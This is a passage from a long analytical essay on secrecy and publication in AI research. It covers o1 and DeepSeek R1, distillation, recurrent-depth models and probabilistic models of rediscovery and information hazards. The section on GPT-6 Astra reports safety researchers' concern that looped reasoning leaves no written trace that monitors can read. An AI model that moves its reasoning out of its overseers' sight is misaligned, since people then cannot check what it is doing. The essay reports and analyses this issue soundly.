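| Mixture-of-experts layers in large language models | January 2017 | GPT-4, March 2023 (press reports, never confirmed) | 6 years 2 months |
| Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning | March 2022 in a simple form, January 2025 in full | o1-preview, September 2024 | 2 years 6 months after the simple form, 4 months before the full one |
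| Recurrent depth | July 2018 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 (press reports) | 8 years 2 months |

Each starting date depends on what counts as the same idea. A team at the Chinese company Baidu had published similar scaling curves in December 2017, and Christiano's team built on older work on learning from preferences. The dates of first use are the latest possible ones, because a company that doesn't disclose its designs may have used an idea years earlier. Google confirmed in February 2024 that Gemini 1.5 had mixture-of-experts layers, but it had built large research models with them by 2021.

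AI has no single engineering sprint, but a reasonable start date is January 2023, when Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI. Five of the six ideas were public by then, and the other was public in a simple form. The visibility claim therefore holds better for these ideas than for the atomic bomb. But this list, like the historical cases, leaves out any ideas that were successfully kept secret.

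A paper could have a long lag even if people noticed it. Human feedback, for example, was of little use for a general assistant until language models could write well. Scaling laws had a short lag because the company that published them was already building GPT-3.

At least some of the people behind each of the six publications worked for companies. Google could have kept the transformer secret, as IBM did with differential cryptanalysis. It applied for a patent but still published, probably because researchers expected to be able to publish and because few people in 2017 thought a better translation system would have much strategic value.

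### o1 and DeepSeek's R1

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason in a chain of thought, and showed that the results improved with more training and more time spent reasoning. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, GPT-4o solved about 12 percent of the problems and o1 solved 74 percent. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the training data or how it scored the model's attempts.

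OpenAI also hid o1's chain of thought from users, who saw only a summary. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, complained that customers had to pay for reasoning tokens they could not see, and quoted OpenAI's explanation that it might want to monitor the hidden text for signs of manipulation. OpenAI also gave competitive advantage as a reason. A rival could have trained its own model to imitate the raw reasoning.

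OpenAI had by then kept the method to itself for more than a year. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes that the first results that convinced the company it could scale up reasoning training came in mid-2023, in a project called RLSlow. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had a promising project called Q*, and in July 2024 that it was working on reasoning under the name Strawberry, but neither report included a method that a competitor could have used.

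The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, with a paper on how it had trained the model. The paper begins with an experiment called R1-Zero, in which DeepSeek gave its base model problems whose answers a program could check. The base model had been trained to predict text, but without prepared examples of long reasoning. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning was in the required format.

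The algorithm, which DeepSeek had published in February 2024, compares several answers to the same question. If answer *i* receives the reward *r<sub>i</sub>*, its advantage is

*A<sub>i</sub>* = (*r<sub>i</sub>* − mean of the rewards) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose the model gives eight answers to a question, and the two correct ones score 1 and the others 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, the question contributes nothing to training.

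During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. Its chains of thought grew much longer, and it began to check and correct its own work without having seen examples of this. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. DeepSeek therefore began R1's training with a few thousand readable examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with training on selected answers. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME, compared with 79.2 percent for the version of o1 that OpenAI released in December.

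DeepSeek therefore matched o1's performance in mathematics with a simple method, but this did not show that OpenAI had used the same one. Mark Chen, then OpenAI's chief research officer, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1, which suggests that the methods overlapped heavily but not that they were identical. DeepSeek also reported in the paper that it had tried scoring each step of the reasoning and searching through a tree of possible steps, both without success. Many outsiders had guessed that o1 depended on something like these approaches.

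DeepSeek kept some things secret, including its training data and training code, and others found that the paper left out important details. In March 2025, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied the published algorithm to a smaller model with 32 billion parameters and scored 30 on AIME, compared with the 47 DeepSeek had reported for that model. They reached 50 after making four changes to the procedure, and they published their code and data.

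R1 also trailed OpenAI's best work. It matched the system OpenAI was selling at the time, but OpenAI had already announced o3, which it would soon release. The announcement came in December 2024, a month before R1 came out, and o3 scored considerably higher than R1.

OpenAI's secret thus lasted about fifteen months before o1 and four months after it. Google's circuits for breaking Bitcoin's cryptography showed a similar pattern, and in both cases rivals learned from the announcement that there was something to find. But DeepSeek had been using reinforcement learning on mathematics since at least February 2024, and it showed a preview of R1 in November, ten weeks after o1-preview, so it could hardly have started from nothing in September. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released a reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day as R1, with a paper on a similar method. At least two teams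 were therefore close to the idea, and OpenAI's announcement probably affected how much they invested in it more than what they knew.

If DeepSeek copied o1's answers, they may have improved its base model, but they don't explain the large gain during R1-Zero's training. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek training on its models' outputs. During peer review for the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published that September, DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning generated by OpenAI's models, although the web pages in its base model's training data included some text those models had written. DeepSeek could not have copied o1's raw reasoning through the normal service, because OpenAI had hidden it.

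### Recurrent depth before GPT-6 Astra

Around 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had improved its coming model, GPT-6 Astra, with a technique that would make less of the model's thinking visible. The technique was recurrent depth, also called looping. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, explains that safety researchers worried because a model's loops leave no written record. Researchers can read a chain of thought, but each loop passes a long list of numbers to the next.

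The technique was already public. Nineteen months earlier, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) had described a language model with recurrent depth in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* and released the model, code and training data. They did not claim to have invented the approach, and wrote that researchers had rediscovered it "in every decade".

Their model has three parts. The prelude *P* turns the input tokens **x** into a list of numbers **e**. The core block *R* starts from a random state **s**<sub>0</sub> and updates it *r* times, and the coda *C* turns the last state into probabilities **p** for the next token:

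**e** = *P*(**x**)

**s**<sub>*i*</sub> = *R*(**e**, **s**<sub>*i*−1</sub>), for *i* = 1, …, *r*

**p** = *C*(**s**<sub>*r*</sub>)

The core block receives **e** in every loop, which keeps the calculation tied to the question and makes it more stable. The model has eight layers, with two in the prelude, four in the core and two in the coda. With 32 loops, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. During training, Geiping and colleagues varied the number of loops at random so that the model would work with more or fewer. To save memory, they adjusted the core block using only the last eight loops. The model has 3.5 billion parameters, and its scores on reasoning tests kept rising with more loops, up to an amount of calculation that would normally require a model with 50 billion parameters.

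Other open work followed. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes a model that repeats its whole stack of layers and adjusts the number of repeats so that it can use less computation on easy tokens. *RecurTrace* (2026) adds looping to a model someone else has trained, without changing the original weights. Sebastian Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026) explained the technique to a general audience within a week of Astra's release. 华尔街见闻's Chinese translation of the article, *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, lists models from ByteDance and Google, and a small open-weight model, Nanbeige4.2-3B.

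It is unclear whether the leading companies overlooked recurrent depth for eight years or were right not to pursue it. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that looping makes a model slower to answer, because each loop adds a full pass through the shared block, and that a standard design also has to store separate intermediate results for every loop. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* adds that a repeated layer is less useful than a new one, which can store additional knowledge. But Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power. The size of the reduction depends on what is being compared, because a looped model needs fewer parameters but each pass through a layer takes as much calculation as before.

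OpenAI seems to use looping sparingly. Pachocki said that the depth of calculation in Astra was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. As Astral Codex Ten explains, a model with four layers that runs its second and third layers three times has a depth of eight, the same as an ordinary model with eight layers. By this measure, the loops in Astra added no more depth than a somewhat taller stack of layers would have. Geiping and colleagues had looped their small model far more heavily.

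Before The Information's report, OpenAI's secret was that recurrent depth was worth using in a leading model. This feasibility knowledge may have been more valuable to competitors than another paper on the method, though some of them may already have had it. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı* relays a report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also discussed the technique. Pachocki promised to publish more about Astra's architecture later, but outsiders don't yet know which layers the model repeats, how OpenAI trained them or how much they improved the model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had moved on to a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

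Employees also carry ideas between companies. Łukasz Kaiser co-wrote the transformer paper and *Universal Transformers* while he worked at Google. He was a researcher at OpenAI by the time of its recorded talk *Learning Powerful Models* (2025). There is no evidence that he brought recurrent depth into Astra, but OpenAI did not need to read the paper to know about the idea.

### How the companies came to publish less

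OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 in 2020 gave the number of parameters and layers, the sources of the training data and the amount of compute. Its report on GPT-4 in March 2023 gave none of these, citing competition and safety. Other American companies soon disclosed similarly little about their best models.

Google had been more open about research than about products, but it became less open about research too. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, from interviews with unnamed current and former staff, that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish. They said that papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic faced a six-month embargo, and that researchers had to persuade more colleagues before they could release anything. One researcher told the newspaper that he could not imagine the company publishing the transformer papers now. These accounts don't include how many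 papers DeepMind delayed or what was in them.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, also suggests that companies are disclosing less. It cites a transparency index that scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their models, including data, compute and testing. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers had changed some of the questions and added companies, which may explain part of the fall. The score also covers many things other than ideas, so a company could publish a new training method and still score badly because it disclosed nothing about its data.

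OpenAI's mathematical work in autumn 2026 shows that a company can publish results without revealing its methods. It announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September. On 6 October it published 722 mathematical manuscripts from the same unreleased model, many with computer-checkable proofs. Mathematicians could build on the theorems, but rival companies could not learn from them how to train such a model. Rivals did learn from the release that a language model could produce this kind of work, just as they had learned about reasoning from o1.

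### What Chinese laboratories and OpenAI still publish

Chinese companies, by contrast, became more open. Besides the R1 paper, DeepSeek published long technical reports on its base models, including how it balanced the load among the networks in a mixture-of-experts layer and how it reduced the memory that attention needs. Moonshot AI, Alibaba and ByteDance have also published methods along with weights. Their papers leave gaps, as the attempts to reproduce R1 showed, but contain far more about method than the reports that accompany leading American models.

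DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained why the company publishes its work in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. He thought closed source gave only a temporary advantage when a technology was changing quickly, and that the company's real protection was the experience its team gained. He also said publishing helped attract talented people. A company that is behind has less to lose from publishing than the leader does, so it may stop publishing if it catches up.

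In November 2026, OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. The figures appeared in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by Pachocki. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that leading companies usually treat such figures as trade secrets, and that those of OpenAI's competitors are not available.

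The measure is log-perplexity, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token in a test text. Lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's internal code and GPT-4 about 0.91, while the model that began to solve open mathematical problems scored about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37 to 40 and then to 47 percent. The typical probability is a geometric mean, so it falls sharply when the model gives a correct token a very low probability.

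Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would help competitors see where OpenAI stood. He published them because he wanted companies to agree on limits based on such a measure, and to pass each limit only once they could monitor and understand their models well enough. The essay contains no new training method. Rivals learned from it that large improvements in pretraining were still possible, which is again feasibility knowledge.

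thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the curve is nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. On this reading, most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from training after the pretraining stage, especially the reasoning methods behind o1. The curve then falls steeply in 2026. Pachocki attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a smaller extent to automation. Toby Ord suspects that the shape is partly an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that the set of test data is small. A change in how the models divide text into tokens could also distort the comparison.

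If the fall is real, OpenAI has probably found pretraining ideas that it has not published. The figures can't show how many, because a bigger computer or better data would also lower the curve.

### Whether closure has bought a lead

The most common measure of the closed companies' lead is the open-weight lag, which is how long models that anyone can download take to match the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the field, estimated the lag at about a year in November 2024 and about four months in May 2026. Epoch used different methods for the two estimates, so the lag may not have shrunk by as much as they suggest. But there is no sign that the closed companies' lead grew over this period, even though they published less and less.

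That is evidence that the leading companies gained little lead time by publishing less, though it has two weaknesses. We don't know how short the lag would have been if they had kept publishing everything. The lag is also measured from when a company releases a model, not from when it has the idea. R1 came four months after o1-preview but about eighteen months after OpenAI's first convincing results. In the months before release, OpenAI could use the method to build better models, while nobody else could study the product.

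If open-weight models catch up with a system in four months, a paper released after DeepMind's six-month embargo comes too late to help them, so they must be catching up in some other way.

MIT FutureTech's study of 809 language models attributes 80 to 90 percent of the performance differences between frontier models to training compute. Company-specific advantages mattered more for smaller models, where some companies needed much less compute than others to reach the same level. But the study also found that two models from one company could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 40, so a company's name is a poor proxy for the ideas it holds. The study measured only benchmark performance, for models released between 2022 and 2025.

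Hans Gundlach and colleagues, also at MIT, studied which algorithmic advances had saved the most compute. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team trained small models with and without the main innovations, and could account for less than a 100-fold gain, even after adding estimates from other papers. They then compared networks of different sizes and found the transformer's advantage over its predecessor grew with scale. Allowing for this, they could explain a nearly 7,000-fold gain, most of it due to the transformer.

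If the researchers are right, one published paper contributed more than all the smaller improvements together. A company's unpublished refinements would then give it only a modest advantage, unless one of them also became more valuable with scale. But the researchers could test only ideas they knew about, and the period they studied ended in 2023, before the leading companies had kept their research private for long. A small laboratory might also see almost no benefit when testing an idea that gains value with scale, so a company with a great deal of compute could recognize the value of a published paper before anyone else.

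In distillation, the developer of a weaker model asks a stronger one many questions and trains the weaker model on the answers. This can replace both ideas and compute. The experiments on reasoning models allow a comparison between distillation and using the published idea, because several teams started from the same base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters.

| How the team trained the model | AIME 2024 score |
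|---|---|
| ByteDance and Tsinghua, with DeepSeek's published algorithm | 30 |
| DeepSeek, with its own reinforcement learning | 47 |
| ByteDance and Tsinghua, after four changes | 50 |
| DeepSeek, by training on selected outputs, mostly from R1 | 72.6 |

The details missing from the paper accounted for about 17 points. Training on R1's outputs added another 20 or more, without any reinforcement learning on the smaller model. A company that publishes nothing may therefore still lose much of its lead if it sells access to its model. This is a good reason to hide chains of thought, and Kahn notes that looping could also make distillation harder, because part of the reasoning never becomes text.

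American companies say that such copying is common. In February 2026, Anthropic claimed that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. That number does not show how much the copying improved the Chinese models, a question in which Anthropic has a commercial interest. Still, copying is another reason why a short lag between closed and open-weight models is weak evidence that the ideas are public.

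Training data is the hardest of the four causes to assess because companies rarely describe it in detail, even when they publish the weights and the method. For example, ByteDance and Tsinghua had to assemble their own training problems because DeepSeek had not released the ones it used.

Outsiders cannot tell how many important ideas AI companies have left unpublished. Some secrets leak or get rediscovered, and models with published weights are not far behind, but both would be true whether the leading companies held two such ideas or twenty. If the table of six ideas had been drawn up in August 2024, it would have listed no leading system for reasoning trained by reinforcement learning, although OpenAI had known for about a year that the method worked. Pachocki writes that deep learning has a long history of "simple insights being missed for years", and expects that AI systems could produce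 many new ones for pretraining as early as 2027. Each company would then decide whether to publish them.

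## Models of what withholding a result achieves

A company deciding whether to publish a training method has to judge what others would do with it and how soon they would discover it on their own. Physicists faced the same questions in 1939 and sometimes guessed wrong. Simple models show which facts matter most and how much the answer changes when a guess is wrong, though they can't supply the facts themselves.

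### Who gains from publication

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publishing a result that people could misuse increases or reduces misuse. Attackers can use the result to cause harm and defenders can use it to prevent harm, so the answer depends on who gains more. The framework leaves out accidents, military instability and the ordinary benefits of science, so publishing a result could increase misuse and still be worthwhile.

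Publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not have got it anyway. Those who gain most are capable enough to apply the result but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". The zone differs for each part of a publication. A scientific insight helps strong laboratories that had not quite reached it. Code matters more to weaker groups, since a strong laboratory could write its own from the paper. Model weights matter most to people who can't afford to train a model.

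Defenders gain little from publication if they already know about the danger or have no effective defence. A centrifuge blueprint, for example, does not help anyone build a better bunker. A defence may also be too expensive to install everywhere. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. He knew of no simple and completely effective remedy except to stop using master keys, and owners would have had to change their locks building by building.

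Researchers often defend publication by saying that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is a good question for a journal or a professional body, because if everyone uses this defense, everything gets published. But a company whose rivals will not follow the same rule still needs to know how soon those rivals would publish, because that determines how much time it can gain by withholding the result.

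### Why software flaws are a poor guide to AI

When OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, the company and its critics borrowed arguments from computer security. In that field, waiting for a fix before publishing a flaw works well because programmers can often fix it completely within weeks and send the update to users automatically. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw on their own, so keeping it secret gains little.

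Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI is different because its misuse often exploits social habits rather than faulty code. In one case, criminals successfully imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The fraud worked because people recognize each other by voice, which is a useful habit that a software update can't change. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but somebody would have to monitor ordinary calls and deal with false alarms. Attackers can also adapt to a detector. University of Washington researchers built Grover, a model that writes fake news, and found that the articles their detector let through were harder to detect afterwards.

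They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. The argument is weaker for AI that attacks software, since programmers can still fix the flaws it finds. The argument also concerns misuse of the finished system. A general training method is several steps away from any particular fraud, so it is much harder to say who gains from it.

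### Hazards from data, ideas and attention

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Three of Bostrom's categories matter most for research. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea that a well-prepared developer can use without the details. An *attention hazard* comes from pointing out which of many ideas or facts is important, even if all of them are already public.

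Published material may do further harm because of the attention hazard. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* argues that each citation of a dangerous public result makes the technical details a little easier to find. Attempts at secrecy can also attract attention, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the idea is valuable. Google's announcement about its quantum circuits, for example, drew attention to papers the company had already published.

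Public warnings carry a similar risk. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018), American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme. In both this case and the quantum case, people learned what to pursue without a secret method leaking out.

### How soon somebody else finds the result

Suppose one team withholds a result that four other teams could find, each at an average rate of 0.25 a year. If the rates are constant and the teams work independently, the combined rate is 4 × 0.25 = 1 a year, so the expected wait for the first rediscovery is one year. The probability that none of the four has found the result after *t* years is e<sup>−*t*</sup>, which is 61 percent after six months, 37 percent after one year and 14 percent after two.

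A team that rediscovers the result may also keep it secret. If only two of the four teams would publish, the rate of publication is 0.5 a year and the expected wait is two years. If AI assistance makes every team three times as fast, each wait falls to a third.

| | Expected wait for the first rediscovery | Expected wait for publication, if half would publish |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI assistance | 1 year | 2 years |
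| With AI assistance that triples the rate | 4 months | 8 months |

The holder is often worried about one particular rival. If that rival is one of the two teams that would not publish, it can find the result itself, at a rate of 0.25 a year, or read about it when one of the two teams that would publish does so, at a combined rate of 0.5 a year. Its expected wait is then 1/0.75 years, or 16 months. This is longer than the expected wait until somebody has the result, but shorter than the four years the rival would need on average by itself.

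These rates are invented, and real ones are hard to measure. Outsiders took two months to match Google's circuits, which would fit a combined rate of about six a year, but this is a single case, and the outsiders knew there was something to find.

The assumption that the rate of independent discovery is constant is often badly wrong, because an idea becomes easier to find as related work appears. Ord counted the people who thought of the chain reaction independently and found that the rate rose from about 0.2 a year in the five years after Szilard's idea to about 150 a year in the week after the news of fission. A 1938 estimate of how long the secret would last, based on the previous five years, would have been too long by a factor of several hundred.

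The expected wait also depends on the assumption that the teams are independent. If all four are waiting for the same missing piece, such as a new measurement or a faster computer, they may all find the result at about the same time. In the extreme case they behave like a single team, and the expected wait for the first rediscovery is four years instead of one.

A holder who doesn't know the rate can learn about it by waiting. Suppose the combined rate is equally likely to be 2 a year or 0.2 a year, which gives an expected wait of six months or five years. If nobody has found the result after one year, the probability of the slower rate rises from 50 to 86 percent, so a secret that has lasted is more likely to keep lasting. But this works only if the holder would hear about a rediscovery. Anyone who reasoned this way about public-key cryptography would have been misled, because GCHQ had discovered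 it and kept it secret.

### When several people hold the same secret

Each rediscovery of a withheld result adds another person or team that could publish it. Suppose five have the result, and each has a 20 percent chance of publishing it. If they decide independently, the probability that none of them publishes is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33 percent, so there is about a 67 percent chance that at least one does.

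Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this can happen even if everyone is trying to do what is best for the world. In their model, an action such as publishing a result has a true value *V*, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Each of *N* holders estimates the value with a random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If *p* is the probability that one holder mistakenly gets a positive estimate, the probability that at least one does is

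1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

If the errors follow a normal distribution and *V* is one standard deviation below zero, *p* is about 16 percent. The probability that somebody acts is about 50 percent with four holders and 58 percent with five. The most optimistic person decides for everyone, and with more people, the highest estimate is likely to be further from the truth.

The formula assumes that the holders' errors are independent, but people who share the same evidence, training or employer tend to make the same mistakes. If the five holders in the first example always made the same decision, the secret would have an 80 percent chance of lasting. If they decided together half the time and independently the other half, the chance would be about 56 percent. The chance can also be lower than the 33 percent the formula gives. If exactly one of the five always wanted to publish, and each was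 equally likely to be that person, each would still have a 20 percent chance of wanting to publish, but the secret would never last.

Outside events can change the minds of everyone withholding a result at once. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realized in 1939 that uranium might make a bomb and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he told his colleagues because he feared that Germany was working on one. Other physicists who had kept quiet out of similar concerns now had the same reason to speak to their own governments.

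Bostrom and colleagues propose that holders make themselves less likely to act alone by sharing their reasoning, acting only if the benefit looks well above zero, or accepting a group decision. If five holders each have an independent 20 percent chance of favouring publication, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one favours it, but only about a 6 percent chance that it wins a majority vote.

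The same mathematics applies in reverse when any one person can block an action. Four agencies reviewed wartime patent applications, and a single objection was enough to keep an application secret. If each agency had an independent 20 percent chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless application, officials would have kept 59 percent of harmless applications secret. Requiring a committee's unanimous consent to publish therefore replaces a bias towards publication with one towards secrecy.

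A serious objection is that progress has often depended on people who defied their peers. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They reply that we may remember cases where defiance succeeded better than cases where it failed, and that a fair vote might include outsiders whom the decision affects. The second reply is hard to apply to a secret scientific result, because outsiders can't judge the result without learning at least part of it.

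### Why proof of feasibility is worth so much

A government considering a project like the atomic bomb may not know whether it will cost millions or billions, or take years or decades. Ord compares its position to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays their bid but only the highest bidder gets the prize. The government chooses how much to spend, and if that is not enough, it loses the money and gets no weapon.

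Suppose the weapon would be worth $6 billion to the government and cost $2 billion to develop, but has only a 20 percent chance of working. The expected benefit is $1.2 billion, so the project is not worth funding. If a rival then demonstrates the weapon, the expected benefit rises to $6 billion and the project is worth funding, even though the government has learned nothing about how to build the weapon. The demonstration matters most when a government is almost convinced. With these figures, a government that put the chance above one in three would have funded the project anyway.

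The comparison with an auction is imperfect, because a government can spend a little to find out more before it commits, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. Proof from a rival is worth less when early research is cheap and informative, and more when the only convincing test is the full project, as with an idea for AI that works only in very large models.

In the rediscovery model, proof that a result is feasible can draw in more teams and make each team work faster. A company that sells a new kind of AI model but hides the method should therefore expect the method to stay secret for less time than if it had not released the model.

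### Openness in AI now and later

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* appeared in 2017, when leading AI companies still published much of their research. It separates the near-term effects of openness from its effects on the arrival of very advanced AI. Bostrom expected openness to be mostly beneficial in the near term, because more people could use existing techniques at little extra cost. He was less sure how it would affect the speed of research, because companies waste less effort when they share ideas but may invest less if they can't profit from them exclusively.

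His main long-term concern was that openness would narrow the gaps between competitors. If every developer has the same algorithms, the remaining differences come mainly from computing power and data. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to build and test once the rest of a system is finished. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and stay ahead, but one with a four-month lead cannot. A close race also discourages safety measures that make a system slower or less capable.

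Openness also has benefits, because it makes a small group less likely to monopolize advanced AI and lets outsiders look for dangers. Bostrom suggests that outsiders help more with safety than with performance, because developers get plenty of objective feedback on a system's capability but can easily deceive themselves about its safety. He therefore favours openness about safety techniques and a developer's goals, even where sharing algorithms would be harmful.

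A developer could publish early, when the ideas would spread anyway before they became dangerous, and stop later. But part of the case for openness is that it reassures competitors that they will share the benefits, and a developer who is free to stop publishing can't offer that reassurance.

Bostrom called his analysis tentative. The case for closure depends on secrecy producing a useful lead, and the open-weight lag gives little sign that it has. His earlier paper describes how secrecy might fail to produce one even when every new idea starts out secret. If a country can keep only about one generation of weapons secret, inventing new ones faster will bring both sides to more destructive weapons sooner without lengthening its lead.

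### What secrecy does to the people who practise it

These models treat secrecy as affecting only outsiders. Kantrowitz (1989), an engineering professor who had chaired an industrial research laboratory, argued in "The Weapon of Openness" that it also damages the institutions that keep the secrets. He distinguished ordinary errors, which can be corrected without embarrassment, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people want to protect for reasons of prestige, politics or money. Critics can attack a cherished error in journals and at meetings when science is open, but he thought that in a secret project the dispute almost always becomes a political battle that the more powerful side wins.

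Kantrowitz also argued that people learn to use secrecy to hide waste and advance their careers, and that others copy them when they see that it works. Because this takes time, he accepted that secrecy could work briefly in an emergency, when an organization has just recruited people with the habits of open science. This exception covers the Manhattan Project. *Security Classification of Information*, a history of American secrecy rules, similarly argues that officials who use secrecy to limit debate can undermine the government's credibility and efficiency, and gives the example of radioactive fallout from weapons tests.

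Kantrowitz's best example is from cryptography. Bobby Inman, a former director of the NSA, had objected to open research because it might show other countries that their codes were weak. Kantrowitz pointed out that the NSA must therefore have expected those countries' secret programmes to miss things that a handful of academics could find. If so, the NSA's own programme might be missing things too.

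But the essay contains few other examples and no measurements. Kantrowitz points out that technology developed fastest in open societies, but those societies were also richer and differed in many other ways. Several secret programmes have also done well for longer than his exception allows. A secret programme developed stealth aircraft in peacetime, and the NSA had already worked in secret for more than two decades when it began withholding differential cryptanalysis.

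These successes are weaker evidence than they look, because sponsors have most reason to hide the secret programmes that failed. Private companies also develop products in secret without their work obviously getting worse, but customers and competitors eventually expose their mistakes, whereas a secret government programme may never face such a test.

Secrecy can also do damage sooner than Kantrowitz thought. In 1941, the chairman of the American uranium committee filed away the MAUD report, and his scientists couldn't object because they didn't know he had it. Kantrowitz claimed that secrecy makes errors harder to correct and that the damage grows steadily with time. The evidence supports the first claim better than the second.

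### When a short delay is worth its cost

A delay improves security only if something makes the result less dangerous before the delay ends. For example, defenders may finish a fix, or a war may end before the enemy can build the weapon. The rediscovery model roughly estimates the chance that a secret lasts long enough. The table uses the earlier rate of publication, 0.5 a year, and the rate with AI assistance, 1.5 a year.

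| Time the defenders need | Chance of no publication before then | The same, with AI assistance |
|---|---|---|
| One month, to fix a software flaw | 96% | 88% |
| Six months, to build and test a safety mechanism | 78% | 47% |
| Three years, to replace a widely used form of cryptography | 22% | 1% |

Faster rediscovery only slightly lowers the chance of keeping a result secret for a month, but it leaves almost no chance of keeping it secret for three years. A holder who needs a delay of years should plan for the result to come out early, and put more effort into speeding up the defence than into keeping the secret.

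The likely attackers matter as much as the time. Lewis and colleagues argue that when the only plausible attackers are a few sophisticated groups, a result that is easy to discover is fairly safe to share, because they probably have it already. With many unsophisticated attackers, even an easy discovery may be worth withholding, because most of them would never discover it themselves. Withholding the same result could therefore be useless against a foreign laboratory but effective against criminals. It gains little against either if they lack something else they need, such as plutonium or computing power.

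Defenders also need access to the result. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins appeared not to neutralize. They withheld its genetic sequence because there was no known treatment, but this also limited how many laboratories could look for a treatment. When other laboratories received samples of the bacterium, their tests found that existing antitoxins did neutralize the toxin. Wider private sharing from the start would probably have corrected the mistake sooner, with less risk than putting the sequence in a public database.

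A delay is much more likely to last if only one team has the result, or if several teams have agreed to decide together, than if five teams can each publish when they like. The team must also be able to keep its success secret, which is impossible if defenders need a public warning or the company wants to sell a product that depends on the result.

Secrecy also does more harm the longer it lasts. Other researchers lose the chance to build on the result, as Gross found for wartime patents, and mistakes go uncorrected for longer. A delay should therefore end on a fixed date or after a clearly defined event, and somebody outside the project should have the power to enforce that limit. Breit's committee promised authors eventual publication without such a limit or anyone outside the project to enforce it.

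## Attempts to restrict publication and their use for AI research

Breit's committee was helped by the war and by the cooperation of American physics journals. Most later attempts to withhold research had neither. The four in the table differ in who decided, how early they decided and what power they had to enforce the decision.

| Attempt | Who decided | At what stage | With what force | What happened |
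|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act of 1946, tested in 1979 | Officials, then a judge | Before printing | Criminal penalties and a court order | A ban of six months, until a newspaper printed similar material |
| Review of cryptography papers, early 1980s | The author, on the NSA's advice | On submission to a journal | None | The NSA raised concerns about 2 of the first 46 papers |
| NSDD-189, 1985 | The agency funding the research | Ideally before the research began | Binding on federal agencies | Most university research stayed open |
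| H5N1 influenza papers, 2011–12 | Journals and authors, on a panel's advice | After the journals had the papers | None in the United States | Full publication about half a year later |

### Nuclear secrets and *The Progressive*

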